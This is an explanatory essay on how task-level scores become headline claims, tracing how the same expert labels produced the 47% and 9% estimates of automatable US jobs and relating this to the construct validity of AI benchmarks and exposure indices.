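# From task scores to claims about AI capability: lessons from the dispute over automatable jobs

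## The dispute over automatable jobs and the problem it shares with AI testing

Since the early 2010s, economists and computer scientists have tried to estimate how much of today's paid work machines could do. Their results usually reach the public as a percentage of jobs. The two best-known estimates for the United States are 47% and 9%, and both start from the same expert judgements.

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated that 47 per cent of US employment was in occupations at high risk of "computerisation", meaning that computer-controlled equipment could take over the whole occupation. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, economists at the ZEW research centre in Mannheim, revisited the question for the OECD in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016). They looked at what individual workers do, whereas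 Frey and Osborne had scored whole occupations, and they estimated 9 per cent both for the United States and on average across 21 countries. The Oxford data covered about 138 million American jobs, so on that base the two US estimates differ by more than 50 million jobs.

The OECD's *Automation, skills use and training* (Nedelkoska and Quintini, 2018) again built on the 2013 expert assessment, this time for 32 countries. According to the OECD's *Going Digital*, it found that 14 per cent of jobs had a likelihood of automation of at least 70 per cent, and another 32 per cent had a likelihood between 50 and 70 per cent. Commentators often compare the 14 per cent with the 47 per cent, but the 14 per cent is an average over many countries. The technology news site GeekWire reported that the figure for the United States alone was 10 per cent, very close to the 2016 study's figure.

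The 47 per cent figure became famous. Other researchers applied the Oxford scores to their own countries, and Arntz and colleagues list results of about 35 per cent for Finland and 59 per cent for Germany. According to Bruegel's biographical page *Carl Frey*, the Bank of England and the World Bank used the method, as did a BBC tool that showed people the risk to their own job. In a New York Times article that the Khaleej Times ran as *The AI revolution will change work. Nobody agrees how*, Kessler (2023) recalled headlines about robots wiping out half the world's jobs.

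*Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), a report from President Obama's Executive Office, cited both figures, saying that estimates of jobs threatened over the next decade or two ranged from 9 to 47 per cent. For context, it added that shrinking or closing businesses destroy about 6 per cent of US jobs every three months. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 6 per cent measures jobs that disappeared and the other two are estimates of jobs that machines might be able to do.

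After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers turned to scoring how much language models, the text-producing AI systems behind such chatbots, could affect work. A team from OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania found that 80 per cent of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected. According to a review of the field by the research group Epoch AI, the raters in that study judged whether such a system could more than double the speed of a task. The degree to which AI could speed up an occupation's tasks is usually called exposure. It is not a forecast of job loss, and the economist David Autor told Kessler that "affected" could mean "made better, made worse, disappeared, doubled".

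Frey and Osborne's estimate was roughly five times their critics' (47 divided by 9 is 5.2). The larger ratios that appear elsewhere don't measure this disagreement. McKinsey estimated in a 2017 paper, cited by Kessler, that machines could do about half of all work but only 5 per cent of occupations, a tenfold difference that comes from counting different units. Some of the newer language-model scores differ by more than a factor of ten.

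### What the authors did and did not claim

Frey and Osborne wrote that they were estimating technical potential. They described the occupations in their high-risk group as "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". In the section on limitations they added, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They left out wages, the price of machinery, regulation and political resistance, and they declined to predict how many years engineers would need to overcome the remaining technical obstacles. They considered only the mix of jobs that existed in 2010, which excluded any new kinds of work.

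Five years later, Osborne and Frey (2018) put the point more strongly in *Automation and the future of work*. They wrote that their study "wasn't even a prediction" and that they had said nothing about the pace of automation. The study's limitations section supports the first statement. The second is hard to reconcile with the 2013 text, where they called their probability scale "a rough timeline" and expected machines to replace workers in high-probability occupations "relatively soon", with a slower period to follow. That text gave readers some reason to take the 47 per cent for a forecast.

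Later writers also dropped the hedge "unspecified number of years" from the Oxford result, turning a loose remark about timing into a specific period. Arntz and colleagues summarised the result as work that computers could perform within the next 10 to 20 years. The White House staff wrote "over the next decade or two".

Arntz and her co-authors were just as firm that their own 9 per cent should not be read as expected job losses. Firms adopt new technology slowly, for economic, legal and social reasons. Workers can shift to other tasks when a machine takes over some of their old ones. New technology also creates demand for labour, both in making the machines and through lower prices and higher incomes. They also suspected that the Oxford experts had overstated what machines could do. The 9 per cent rests on the same expert judgements, so it would be too high as well.

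They concluded that automation was unlikely to destroy large numbers of jobs, but this conclusion relies heavily on other economic research, including an estimate that computerisation had created a net 11.6 million jobs across 27 European countries between 1999 and 2010. It does not follow from the 9 per cent figure alone, and a figure of 47 per cent would not have refuted it.

### How task descriptions become a percentage

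A task is one described piece of work, such as preparing monthly invoices. An occupation is a category in an official classification, such as "bookkeeping, accounting, and auditing clerks", which comes with a list of tasks. A job is the work one particular person does. Two clerks in the same occupation can have different jobs if one spends the day alone with the accounts while the other meets customers about unpaid bills.

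Frey and Osborne took their descriptions from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The 2010 version covered 903 occupations, with lists of tasks and ratings of the abilities each occupation needs. The scale for manual dexterity runs from screwing in a light bulb to performing open-heart surgery. The 2016 and 2018 studies used PIAAC, the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, in which individual workers report what they do at work. O\*NET holds a single profile for all bookkeeping clerks, whereas in PIAAC the clerk who works alone and the clerk who deals with customers can give different answers.

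A label is a judgement that a rater attaches to a task or an occupation. Frey and Osborne, with a group of machine-learning researchers, labelled 70 occupations, giving each a 1 if they considered all its tasks automatable and a 0 if not. A statistical model then used these labels to give all 702 occupations a score between 0 and 1. The score estimates automatability, meaning whether machines could technically do the work, regardless of the cost or how likely anyone would be to use them.

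An aggregation rule turns many scores into one number. Suppose the clerk's occupation consists of ten equally important tasks and machines can do six of them. The same task ratings give the occupation a score of 0 if machines must be able to do every task, 1 if a majority is enough, and 0.6 if the rule takes the average.

A cut-off is the score above which an item counts as "high risk", "exposed" or "passed". *The Future of Employment* has it at 0.7. Written out, the headline figure is

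share at high risk = Σ nₒ · 1(pₒ > 0.7) / Σ nₒ

where nₒ is the number of people employed in occupation o, pₒ is the occupation's score, and 1(·) equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it does not. Bookkeeping clerks scored 0.98, so all of them entered the 47 per cent. At 0.69 none of them would have. Arntz and colleagues kept a line at 70 per cent but scored individual workers, so that some clerks could fall above it and others below.

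Construct validity is the extent to which a score measures what its users say it measures. Frey and Osborne raised this problem themselves, noting that nobody had collected the O\*NET data to measure automatability. They pointed to earlier attempts to rank occupations by how easily employers could move them abroad. The economist Alan Blinder had found that some rankings computed from O\*NET put lawyers and judges among the most movable occupations, and data-entry keyers among those almost impossible to move. Such a ranking can be calculated correctly and still be a poor measure of how easily jobs can be moved abroad.

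### The same inference in AI testing

People who test AI systems follow much the same steps. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The testers run a system on the tasks, mark each answer and combine the marks. Then someone, perhaps a tester, a journalist or a minister, makes a claim about what the system can do in a profession. If the tasks involve breaking into computer networks, the claim is about how dangerous the system is.

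The bar examination, which American lawyers take before they can practise, illustrates the sequence. In 2023 OpenAI reported that its language model GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top tenth of test takers. The questions are a sample of legal problems, the marks are the labels, adding them up is the aggregation, and the pass mark is the cut-off. This result describes performance on an exam. The further claim that the model can do a lawyer's job holds only if the questions adequately represent advising clients, negotiating settlements and the rest of what lawyers do.

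In *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne (2023) cited the examination scores and asked whether they had underestimated the near-term scope of automation ten years earlier. They also cautioned that the model might have been repeating answers to common exam questions from its training data. That is a worry about construct validity. To the extent that the model was repeating answers, the score measures recall, and a pass is much weaker evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar case.

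A sound judgement about a task can still lead to a wrong conclusion about a whole occupation. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, impressed by software that could read medical images, predicted that it would do better than radiologists within five or perhaps ten years, and thought the profession was already doomed. Kessler points out that reading images is one of 30 tasks the US government lists for radiologists. By 2023 some in the field were worried about a shortage of radiologists.

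The opposite mistake is to assume that an occupation will last because machines can do few of its tasks. Frey and Osborne object that anyone who counted automatable tasks would have declared the lamplighter's job safe, because no robot could carry a ladder and climb a lamppost. The job disappeared because engineers changed how streets were lit, so nobody needed to do those tasks.

The parallel between the two fields is limited because automatability and exposure scores mostly record opinions about what machines could do. The Oxford raters read descriptions of occupations and judged whether state-of-the-art equipment could perform the tasks, given enough data, but they did not run the equipment. Benchmark testers observe a system's performance, and other people can inspect the output and mark it again. Raters' general optimism about technology can therefore inflate an exposure score directly,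 but it is much less able to inflate a benchmark score. Bad questions, careless marking and leaked answers can still inflate benchmark scores.

On coverage, however, Frey and Osborne had the advantage over benchmark designers. Their 702 occupations accounted for 97 per cent of US employment, and they knew from official statistics how many people worked in each. They had hand labels for only a tenth of the occupations, but they knew the full set they were generalising to. Benchmark designers tend to choose tasks they can write down and mark, and they often can't say what share of a profession's work, or of an attacker's options, those tasks make up.

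Some researchers have combined the two kinds of evidence. Epoch AI describes how Edward Felten and colleagues linked progress on AI benchmarks to the abilities listed in O\*NET, and through those abilities to occupations. The benchmark results are observations, but the links are opinions. The researchers drew them with advice from computer science PhD students in the first version, and surveyed crowd workers in a later one. Anyone who treats a bar examination score as evidence about legal work makes the same kind of link, usually without writing it down.

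## How one set of expert labels gave both 47 and 9 per cent

The 47 per cent and the 9 per cent both come from Frey and Osborne's 70 hand labels. Arntz and colleagues changed how those labels were extended to the rest of the workforce, without consulting new experts or testing any machines. They changed several parts of the method at once, so the cause of the drop is harder to identify than the usual account suggests.

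### From 70 labels to 702 scores

When the raters judged whether machines could do all of an occupation's tasks, they allowed for some simplification of the work. They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about, which Frey and Osborne saw as a protection against bias. Their statistical model was therefore trained only on cases the raters found clear. In *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland (2019) report that 37 of the 70 occupations were labelled automatable, and they note that Frey and Osborne never explained how they combined the experts' opinions.

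To extend the labels to the other 632 occupations, Frey and Osborne needed a description that worked for all of them. The task lists that the raters had read were different for every occupation, so Frey and Osborne used nine of O\*NET's standard ratings instead. Three represent physical difficulty (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped positions), two represent creativity (originality and knowledge of the fine arts), and four represent social intelligence (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others). Frey and Osborne called these three areas "bottlenecks" because they expected engineers to struggle with them for another decade or two. Coelli and Borland counted 246 characteristics of this kind in O\*NET and found no detailed justification for choosing these nine over, say, complex problem-solving or design.

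The next step was to learn which combinations of the nine ratings go with a label of 1. *The Future of Employment* uses a Gaussian process classifier for this. Each occupation is a point in a space with nine dimensions, one for each rating, and the classifier draws a smooth surface over that space. It doesn't fix the shape of the surface in advance. It assumes only that occupations with similar ratings should have similar heights, and a formula sets how similar:

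k(x, x′) = s² · exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

Here d is the distance between the ratings of two occupations, s sets how far the surface can rise or fall, and ℓ sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. A labelled occupation therefore has a strong pull on its close neighbours and almost none on distant ones. The height f at any point then becomes a score between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A height of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a height of 3 gives 0.95, and a height of −3 gives 0.05. The 0.7 cut-off corresponds to a height of about 0.85. For an occupation unlike any of the 70, the surface returns to a height of 0, so the score returns to 0.5.

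A linear model adds up the nine ratings with fixed weights, so a higher persuasion rating always moves the score in the same direction. The Gaussian process can let one rating matter only when another is high. Frey and Osborne's averages suggest why that could be useful. High-risk occupations needed much less originality than low-risk ones (32 against 51 on O\*NET's scale), as the theory of bottlenecks predicts, but more manual dexterity (36 against 22). One likely reason is that a lot of manual work calls for little originality or persuasion, so dexterity alone is a poor guide to risk.

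### What the classifier's accuracy measures

To test the classifier, Frey and Osborne split the 70 occupations at random into two halves, trained it on one half, and compared its scores with the raters' labels in the other. They repeated this a hundred times. Their main measure was the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen occupation labelled 1 than to a randomly chosen occupation labelled 0. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfect sorting gets 1. The Gaussian process averaged 0.894 and the linear model 0.827.

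This is a good result, but it measures how well the classifier matches the raters' labels. The raters had marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, for example. Coelli and Borland found this hard to reconcile with the O\*NET task list, which includes interviewing a firm's staff and interpreting its records in order to advise it. Giving accountants a high score raises the classifier's AUC whether or not the label is right.

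Frey and Osborne distinguished the hand label from whether an occupation is truly computerisable, using a separate symbol for each, and they remark that nobody can observe the truth until the occupation has been computerised. They treated the labels as noisy measurements of that truth. But they had no other measurements, so the 0.98 for bookkeeping clerks is in practice an estimate of how likely the raters were to give that occupation a 1.

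The classifier sometimes disagreed with the experts. They thought waiting tables could not be automated, but the classifier scored it as automatable because the work was similar to other occupations. Osborne and Frey later wrote that the classifier "was proven right" when Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, opened in 2016. One restaurant chain is weak evidence about a whole occupation. Such a disagreement also lowers the classifier's score in the AUC test.

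The AUC also depends only on the order of the scores. If someone halved every score, the AUC would still be 0.894, but no occupation would exceed 0.7. So the AUC can't support a headline count of occupations above a fixed threshold. A second measure in the paper, the log-likelihood, does depend on the size of the scores and also favoured the Gaussian process, but it too compares the scores with the hand labels. Both tests used only occupations that the raters had found easy to judge, so the classifier may do worse on the 632 they didn't label.

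Frey and Osborne concluded from the repeated splits that slight changes to the set of 70 would hardly alter their results. That seems fair for changes within the set, but the splits can't show what would have happened with other raters or with a set that included doubtful cases.

Cut-offs at 0.3 and 0.7 put 47 per cent of employment in the high-risk group, 19 per cent in the medium and 33 per cent in the low. Since most scores lay close to 0 or 1, moving the upper cut-off had less effect than one might expect. Lowering it to 0.3 would have raised the high-risk share from 47 to 66 per cent.

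### From occupations to individual workers

Arntz and colleagues objected that this method treats all bookkeeping clerks alike. They attached the 2013 scores to American workers in the PIAAC survey, then estimated a new score for each worker from what that worker reported doing.

The American PIAAC data gave only the first two digits of each worker's code in ISCO, the international classification of occupations, so one worker could match many Oxford scores. Code 33, for instance, includes both insurance representatives (3321) and police inspectors (3355).

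They solved this in rounds:

1. They entered each worker several times, once for every Oxford score that the two-digit code allowed, and gave the copies equal weights that added up to one.
2. They ran a regression of the scores on the workers' tasks and characteristics, which produced one predicted score per worker.
3. They raised the weight of the copies whose Oxford score lay near the prediction, lowered the weight of the others, and ran the regression again. They repeated this until the weights stopped changing.

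The regression was a fractional model, which means that its outcome can be any value from 0 to 1:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ)))

The x's are a worker's answers and the b's are the weights the regression finds. The Oxford model used the same S-shaped curve to turn heights into scores. But this regression learned from the Oxford classifier's finished scores, such as 0.98 or 0.35, rather than from the zeros and ones used to train the classifier.

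Most of the x's described tasks, while others recorded gender, education, income, tested skills, industry and firm size. Estimated automatability was lower for jobs that needed more education, more cooperation with colleagues or more time spent influencing people, and higher for jobs with a lot of selling, exchanging information or using the hands. Arntz and colleagues then applied the same threshold of 0.7, and 9 per cent of American workers reached it.

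The experts never judged individual workers' jobs. A clerk who spends time influencing people gets a lower score than a clerk who doesn't because, across the sample, people who do this tend to work in occupations with lower Oxford scores. The difference between the two clerks' scores is therefore inferred from differences between occupations.

When Arntz and colleagues copied the Oxford scores directly onto the PIAAC workers, the distribution kept its two peaks, one near 0 and one near 1. When they used the predicted scores, the peaks moved inwards, and few workers had very high or very low values. The researchers attributed this change to the variety of work within occupations.

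Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2017) found in *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* that, using the same data and with other things equal, accounting for the range of tasks within occupations lowered the share of US jobs at risk from 38 to 9 per cent. The think tank Policy Network says the 38 per cent comes from applying Frey and Osborne's occupation-based approach, and attributes the fall to workers specialising in niches that are hard to automate. On this account, the change of data and occupation codes explains nine points of the original gap, from 47 to 38, and the variety of tasks explains the other 29.

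Other things may not have been equal here. In the 2016 comparison, the occupation-based figures were copied scores and the task-based figures were predictions from a regression. If the 38 per cent also came from copied scores, the fall to 9 per cent reflects both letting workers in the same occupation differ and replacing the scores with a regression's predictions. The calculation at the end of this section shows why the second change can lower the share at high risk even if all workers in an occupation do identical work.

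### Bookkeepers and shop assistants

Arntz and colleagues illustrated their explanation with two occupations. Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks have an Oxford score of 0.98, yet only 24 per cent do their job with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Retail salespersons score 0.92, and only 4 per cent work with neither. For these figures they used a different American survey, the Princeton Data Improvement Initiative, because its occupation codes are detailed enough to identify both occupations directly.

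The bookkeepers do show variety within an occupation, since about a quarter of them work in one way and three quarters in another. The shop assistants hardly vary, since some 96 per cent of them deal with other people. Their example is therefore an argument that the Oxford score for the whole occupation was too high, and a better label would have fixed that without any data on individuals.

Neither example shows whether machines could do the work. A clerk who attends one meeting a week counts as doing group work, as does one who spends all day with clients. Contact with customers can also disappear when a firm reorganises a service. Frey and Osborne had written in 2013 that self-service technology had largely replaced cashiers, even though their work requires face-to-face contact.

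The lower figures had some outside support. Arntz and colleagues pointed to Germany, where they estimated 12 per cent and Dengler and Matthes had arrived at 15 per cent by another method. *The future of employment revisited* (Lorenz, Stephany and Kluge, 2023) describes that method as sorting the tasks typical of each profession into routine and non-routine ones, without using the Oxford labels. It scores professions, not individual workers, so a low figure doesn't require data on individuals.

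### The OECD's version

Nedelkoska and Quintini kept closer to the original labels. The Canadian PIAAC data have four-digit occupation codes, so they could identify the workers whose occupations the Oxford group had labelled and did not need to assign several scores to one worker. According to a 2019 presentation by Quintini, they used survey questions resembling the Oxford bottlenecks, estimated how the answers related to the labels in Canada, and applied the result to workers in other countries.

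This removed two possible faults of the 2016 study, the coarse codes and the personal characteristics among the predictors, but the American figure only rose from 9 to 10 per cent. Temizel (2020), in *Who is at risk of automation?*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, rebuilt the model, partly to check whether Canada was the best country to train it on. The results were again 14 per cent overall and 10 per cent for the United States.

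Nedelkoska and Quintini also asked why jobs in other countries are more or less automatable than in Canada. They found that differences within occupations mattered about as much as differences in the mix of occupations. This counts against the practice, common after 2013, of applying American scores unchanged to other countries, but it is weaker evidence about whether the jobs of two clerks in the same American town differ.

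### Frey and Osborne's reply

In April 2018 Osborne and Frey answered both groups of critics. Their sharpest complaint was about the personal characteristics in the 2016 regression. Under that model, they wrote, a female taxi driver with a PhD is less likely to lose her job to self-driving cars than a man who has driven a taxi for decades. In 2013 they had found that people in occupations exposed to automation tend to have less education and lower pay. In their view, the 2016 study had used these consequences as inputs.

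This criticism of the individual scores is convincing. Education may stand in for tasks that the survey doesn't record, which might justify keeping it if the only aim is good prediction, but the model will then give different scores to two people doing the same work. However, the criticism explains little of the gap. Osborne and Frey suggested that the OECD got a higher figure than the Mannheim group, 14 against 9 per cent, because it had left these variables out. But the 14 per cent is an average across countries ranging from Norway, at 6 per cent, to Slovakia, at 33, and the two studies differ by only one percentage point for the United States.

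They also doubted that people in the same occupation do very different work. A taxi driver's or cashier's job is "essentially the same across companies and locations", they wrote, and when self-driving trucks arrive, all truck drivers will be exposed to them. They asked the OECD to publish the spread of scores within each occupation. Where work does vary, they expected firms to simplify it to use the new machines. Farm labourers in 1900 did somewhat different things depending on soil and weather, but nearly all farms in the developed world adopted the tractor.

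The bookkeeping figures suggest that they underrated the variety in some occupations. The tractor argument is harder to answer, because no survey of what workers do today can show which differences between them would survive a reorganisation. It is also separate from the claim about variety, because if firms will simplify the work, even large differences between today's clerks may not protect anyone from automation.

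They objected on statistical grounds that the OECD had used a linear model, which was less accurate on held-out labels as measured by the AUC. They argued that most occupations in their own study scored near 0 or 1 because the classifier was confident, and that its success on held-out labels justified this confidence. But the experts had been confident about all of those labels. A model trained only on clear cases may well be overconfident about unclear ones.

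Finally, they pointed out that the median job in the OECD's results has a 48 per cent probability of automation. Only 14 per cent of jobs lie above 70 per cent, the threshold the OECD used to count a job as at risk. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the OECD would have counted 46 per cent of jobs as at risk, because another 32 per cent lie between 50 and 70 per cent. The Oxford figure depended much less on the threshold.

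### Same experts, different models

Neither side had varied the statistical model while keeping the experts fixed. Lorenz and colleagues did this for Austria, using a new set of experts. In the winter of 2017 to 2018 they surveyed 21 machine-learning specialists and 14 company representatives about the country's most common occupations. They asked whether algorithms or mobile robots would substitute for an occupation's characteristic tasks "to a significant degree" within ten years. This is a lower bar than in Oxford, where a label of 1 meant that all of an occupation's tasks could be automated.

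The experts' answers became two kinds of label. For the binary model, an occupation was labelled 1 or 0 only if at least 75 per cent of the experts agreed, which left 45 occupations. For the fractional model, the label was the share of experts who had said yes. Accounting and bookkeeping clerks, at 0.93, and general office clerks, at exactly 0.75, both became a 1 in the binary data, while secretaries, at 0.61, were dropped. All three kept their original values in the fractional data.

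Lorenz and colleagues then trained the models on German workers in PIAAC, for whom they had four-digit codes, and predicted scores for 2,051 Austrians. They counted a worker as high risk if the predicted score was above 70 per cent. The binary models were logistic regression (logit) and linear discriminant analysis, both standard methods for sorting cases into two classes.

| Model | Label | Tasks used for prediction | Share at high risk |
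|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | yes or no, 50% agreement | each worker's own | 24% |
| Logit | yes or no, 75% agreement | each worker's own | 45% |
| Logit | yes or no, 90% agreement | each worker's own | 57% |
| Discriminant analysis | yes or no, 50% agreement | each worker's own | 25% |
| Discriminant analysis | yes or no, 75% agreement | each worker's own | 48% |
| Discriminant analysis | yes or no, 90% agreement | each worker's own | 54% |
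| Fractional | share of yes answers | each worker's own | 12% |
| Fractional | share of yes answers | median for the occupation | 20% |

The main result is the fall from 45 to 12 per cent. Both figures use individual workers' tasks, so the variety of work within occupations can't explain the difference. But when Lorenz and colleagues gave every worker the median tasks of his or her occupation, the fractional model put 20 per cent at high risk instead of 12. Looking at tasks and not at occupations, which is the popular lesson of the dispute, therefore lowered the estimate by eight points in these data, while switching models lowered it by 33.

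The rows with different levels of agreement use the same expert answers and type of model, and differ only in the rule for admitting an occupation to the training data. The logit puts 57 per cent of workers at high risk under the strictest rule and 24 per cent under the loosest. Frey and Osborne applied the same kind of rule when they labelled only the cases they were confident about. They never published labels for the doubtful cases, so nobody can say how much this affected their figure of 47 per cent, but the Austrian results suggest that it pushed the figure up.

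The 33 points and the eight points do not cleanly divide the gap, because the binary and fractional models differ in more than their equations. They also use different labels and different samples of German workers, 868 for the binary model and 1,658 for the fractional one. The binary model's sharper labels and its exclusion of every disputed occupation both push its scores towards the extremes, and the comparison does not separate these effects from the effect of the equation.

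The apparent effect of each step also depends on the order of the steps. A full comparison would need four results, from two models each run with individual tasks and with occupation medians. Lorenz and colleagues report three, leaving out the binary model with medians. If that result were 50 per cent, for example, the variety of tasks would account for five percentage points in the binary model and eight in the fractional one, and neither number would be more correct. The effect of task variety in the binary model could also be far larger. These results are for Austria and come from different experts answering an easier question, so the proportions may not hold for the American gap.

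Lorenz and colleagues preferred the lower figures, partly because the fractional model predicted held-out cases better, with a correlation of 0.68 against slightly more than 0.6 for the binary models. That is weak support, since the models were predicting different labels for different groups of workers. The ranking of broad occupational groups barely changed from one model to the other, and clerical workers had the highest risk in both.

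### Why predictions bunch near the average

A regression can shrink the high-risk group without any new information about machines. Suppose, for example, that half of all jobs score 0.95 and the other half score 0.05. The average is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.45, and 50 per cent of jobs score above 0.7.

Now suppose that a researcher predicts these scores from survey answers, and that the answers explain a quarter of the variance. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between predictions and scores, which is respectable for survey data. The variance of the predictions is then a quarter of the original variance, so their standard deviation is half the original:

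standard deviation of predictions = √0.25 × 0.45 = 0.225

The average of the predictions is still 0.5, because a regression with a constant term reproduces the average of its outcome. The line at 0.7 now lies 0.2 above the average, or 0.2 / 0.225 = 0.89 standard deviations. If the predictions roughly follow a normal distribution, the share at high risk has fallen from 50 to about 19 per cent, even though the average risk hasn't changed. If the answers explained only a tenth of the variance, the share would be about 8 per cent.

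In this example, the share of jobs counted as high risk falls even if every job has exactly the score of its occupation. It falls only because survey answers predict that score imperfectly. For a worker whose answers are ambiguous, the sensible prediction is near the average, around 0.5, which is too low to count as high risk.

The example differs from the 2016 study, whose scores didn't split evenly between two values. But the same mechanism affected the study's scores, and the two-digit codes must have strengthened it, because a score is harder to predict when a worker could have any of a dozen scores. Real variety within occupations also moves scores towards the middle, and the published shares don't show how much each effect contributed.

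The calculation also helps explain a result that doesn't fit the contrast between binary and fractional models. Nedelkoska and Quintini trained their model on the original yes-or-no labels, so by that contrast they should have found a large high-risk group, but they found only 10 per cent for the United States. If survey answers did not help predict the labels, a binary model would give every worker the same score, equal to the share of ones in its training data. With a share anywhere near the 37 in 70 of the Oxford labels, nobody would pass 0.7. Their median of 48 per cent, with only 14 per cent of jobs above 0.7, is what one would expect if the answers predict the labels weakly. The Austrian binary models had only clear cases to separate, and some 70 coefficients to do it with, which makes extreme scores much easier to reach.

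The type of model and how well the survey predicts the labels both matter mainly because they affect how widely the scores spread. If the scores really are probabilities, the expected share of automatable jobs is their average, which stays at 50 per cent throughout the example. The share above 0.7 is an awkward headline number because it also depends on the quality of the questionnaire. A survey with vaguer questions would have found even fewer jobs at high risk.

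## Deciding what the number is supposed to mean

Even if both sides had reported average scores, readers would still have had to guess whether the number meant technical potential, as the researchers intended, or jobs about to disappear. So the first step is to write down the claim the number is meant to support, before combining scores.

### Five claims that one score can carry

Suppose that an AI system gets a score of 0.8 for preparing monthly invoices. People could quote that number in support of any of these claims:

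| Claim | What it means for the invoices | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The system can do the task under test conditions | It prepared correct invoices from sample accounts | Test results |
| It could do the task with further software | It would prepare them if someone connected it to the firm's accounting program | Building the connection and testing it |
| People use it for the task | Clerks prepare invoices with it | Usage records or surveys |
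| It replaces the worker | The firm employs fewer clerks because of it | Employment data, with a comparison group |
| It causes harm | Customers pay wrong bills, or dismissed clerks stay out of work | Records of the damage, and a reason to blame the system |

Evidence for one claim can be poor evidence for another. Clerks may use a system that saves them only a few minutes and ignore a better one because their employer hasn't approved it. The lamplighters lost their jobs although no machine could do their tasks. A system that sends out wrong invoices can harm customers without replacing anybody.

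The Oxford labels assumed that engineers had enough data, so they are closest to the claim about further software. But much of the public argument was about replacement.

### The rubric of Eloundou and colleagues

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) found that 80 per cent of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected. People familiar with language models and, separately, GPT-4 rated each task on whether access to a language model would let a worker of average skill finish it in half the time or less, at equal quality. Quality counted as equal if the recipient of the work "would not notice or care" about the AI's help.

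The raters sorted tasks into four classes:

- E0, no exposure: the model can't halve the time, or it lowers the quality.
- E1, direct exposure: the model alone can halve the time, as in translating a text or summarising a document of medium length.
- E2, exposure through further software: the model alone may not be enough, but "it is easy to imagine" a program built on it that would halve the time, such as one that searches a firm's own records.
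- E3, exposure through images: halving the time takes a system that can also view and create pictures. Eloundou and colleagues merged this class with E2 in their analyses.

The imagined model could take in only 2,000 words at a time and had no access to facts from the past year. Summarising a long report counted as E2 because somebody would first have to write software to get around the word limit.

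Eloundou and colleagues called the 50 per cent threshold "somewhat arbitrary". They chose it partly because raters could easily understand it, and they expected real savings to be smaller than the estimates. With this threshold, a task on which AI saves 40 per cent of the time gets the same label as one on which it saves nothing.

The rubric's worked examples show how far E2 is from replacement. Prescribing medication for allergies is E2 because a model can suggest diagnoses and write the prescription, but a doctor still has to make the decision. Negotiating a contract is also E2 because each side could write down its views and have a model resolve the dispute, although, according to the rubric, many people would have to agree to work that way.

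To combine the classes, Eloundou and colleagues gave each task a score:

- 1 if it is E1
- δ if it is E2 or E3, with δ = ½
- 0 if it is E0

They chose half to allow for the extra investment the software would require. They did not derive that figure from data on when companies would build the software, or how much of it.

About 15 per cent of US tasks pass the halving test without further software. With further software, the share is 47 per cent by the human labels and 56 per cent by GPT-4's. The range is wider for workers. By the human labels, 3 per cent of workers have more than half of their tasks exposed if only E1 counts, and up to 49 per cent have half or more exposed if E2 and E3 count in full. The published figure, which gives E2 and E3 half weight, is 19 per cent.

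The half weight also makes the published sentences hard to take literally. An occupation in which every task needs further software scores exactly 0.5, so it would not count among those with "over half" of their tasks exposed, even though software could speed up all its tasks.

The study addresses only the first two of the five claims in the table, and it relies on raters' judgement for both. Eloundou and colleagues did not predict a timetable for adoption or distinguish between helping workers and displacing them. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) describe how policy writers still use the 2023 scores without these caveats. They also point out that the scores are based on a model from early 2023 and an American list of tasks.

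Researchers also use the word "exposure" to mean different things. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) defines it as "the automation potential of a task using current AI systems". Prescribing for allergies could score low on that scale because a doctor has to decide, yet still count as exposed if the test is whether AI halves the time the doctor spends on it.

### Rating 18,796 tasks again in 2026

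In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, MIT researchers Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) measured how much such choices matter. They had seven AI models rate all 18,796 pairs of occupation and task in a recent version of O\*NET, using models that anyone can download so that others could repeat the exercise. They kept the halving test and the four classes but updated the imagined system, which could now browse the web and use ordinary office programs through the worker's own accounts. It still had no custom connection to a company's internal systems.

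They varied two parts of the method. The first was context. In one run, the models were given only the task, the occupation and the rubric. In the other, the models were also given up to five passages from news articles and research abstracts, plus survey answers about the occupation, such as how often its workers talk face to face. The models then had to split each task into two to five smaller steps and base the label on the steps that take most of the time.

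The second was calibration. The simplest way to combine seven ratings is to average them. The alternative was to weight some models more than others, so that the combined score came as close as possible to a measure of how much people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for each task.

Without context or calibration, the ratings put 69.0 million US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5. Calibration alone lowered the figure to 49.9 million, context alone lowered it to 39.0 million, and the two together lowered it to 30.1 million. GPT-4's labels from 2023 gave 36.2 million.

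Adding context mainly lowered the scores. It did not make the models better at ranking tasks people use Claude for above tasks they don't. Mouchel and colleagues added the passages, survey answers and instructions together, so nobody can tell which of them lowered the scores.

In calibration, the model that gives the lowest scores fits best, because the usage measure is zero for about 92 per cent of the tasks. This is why one model, Qwen3, received just over half of the total weight. But a zero may only mean that people do the task with another company's product, or haven't tried using AI for it. Calibration therefore mixes evidence about use into a score that is supposed to describe capability. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the uncalibrated version for describing capability.

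People also used Claude for tasks that scored low enough on the calibrated index to count as no exposure. These made up 304 of the 1,288 tasks with recorded Claude use. One was documenting patients' medical histories in critical care. Nurses can get help with the writing even if the AI doesn't halve the time the whole task takes.

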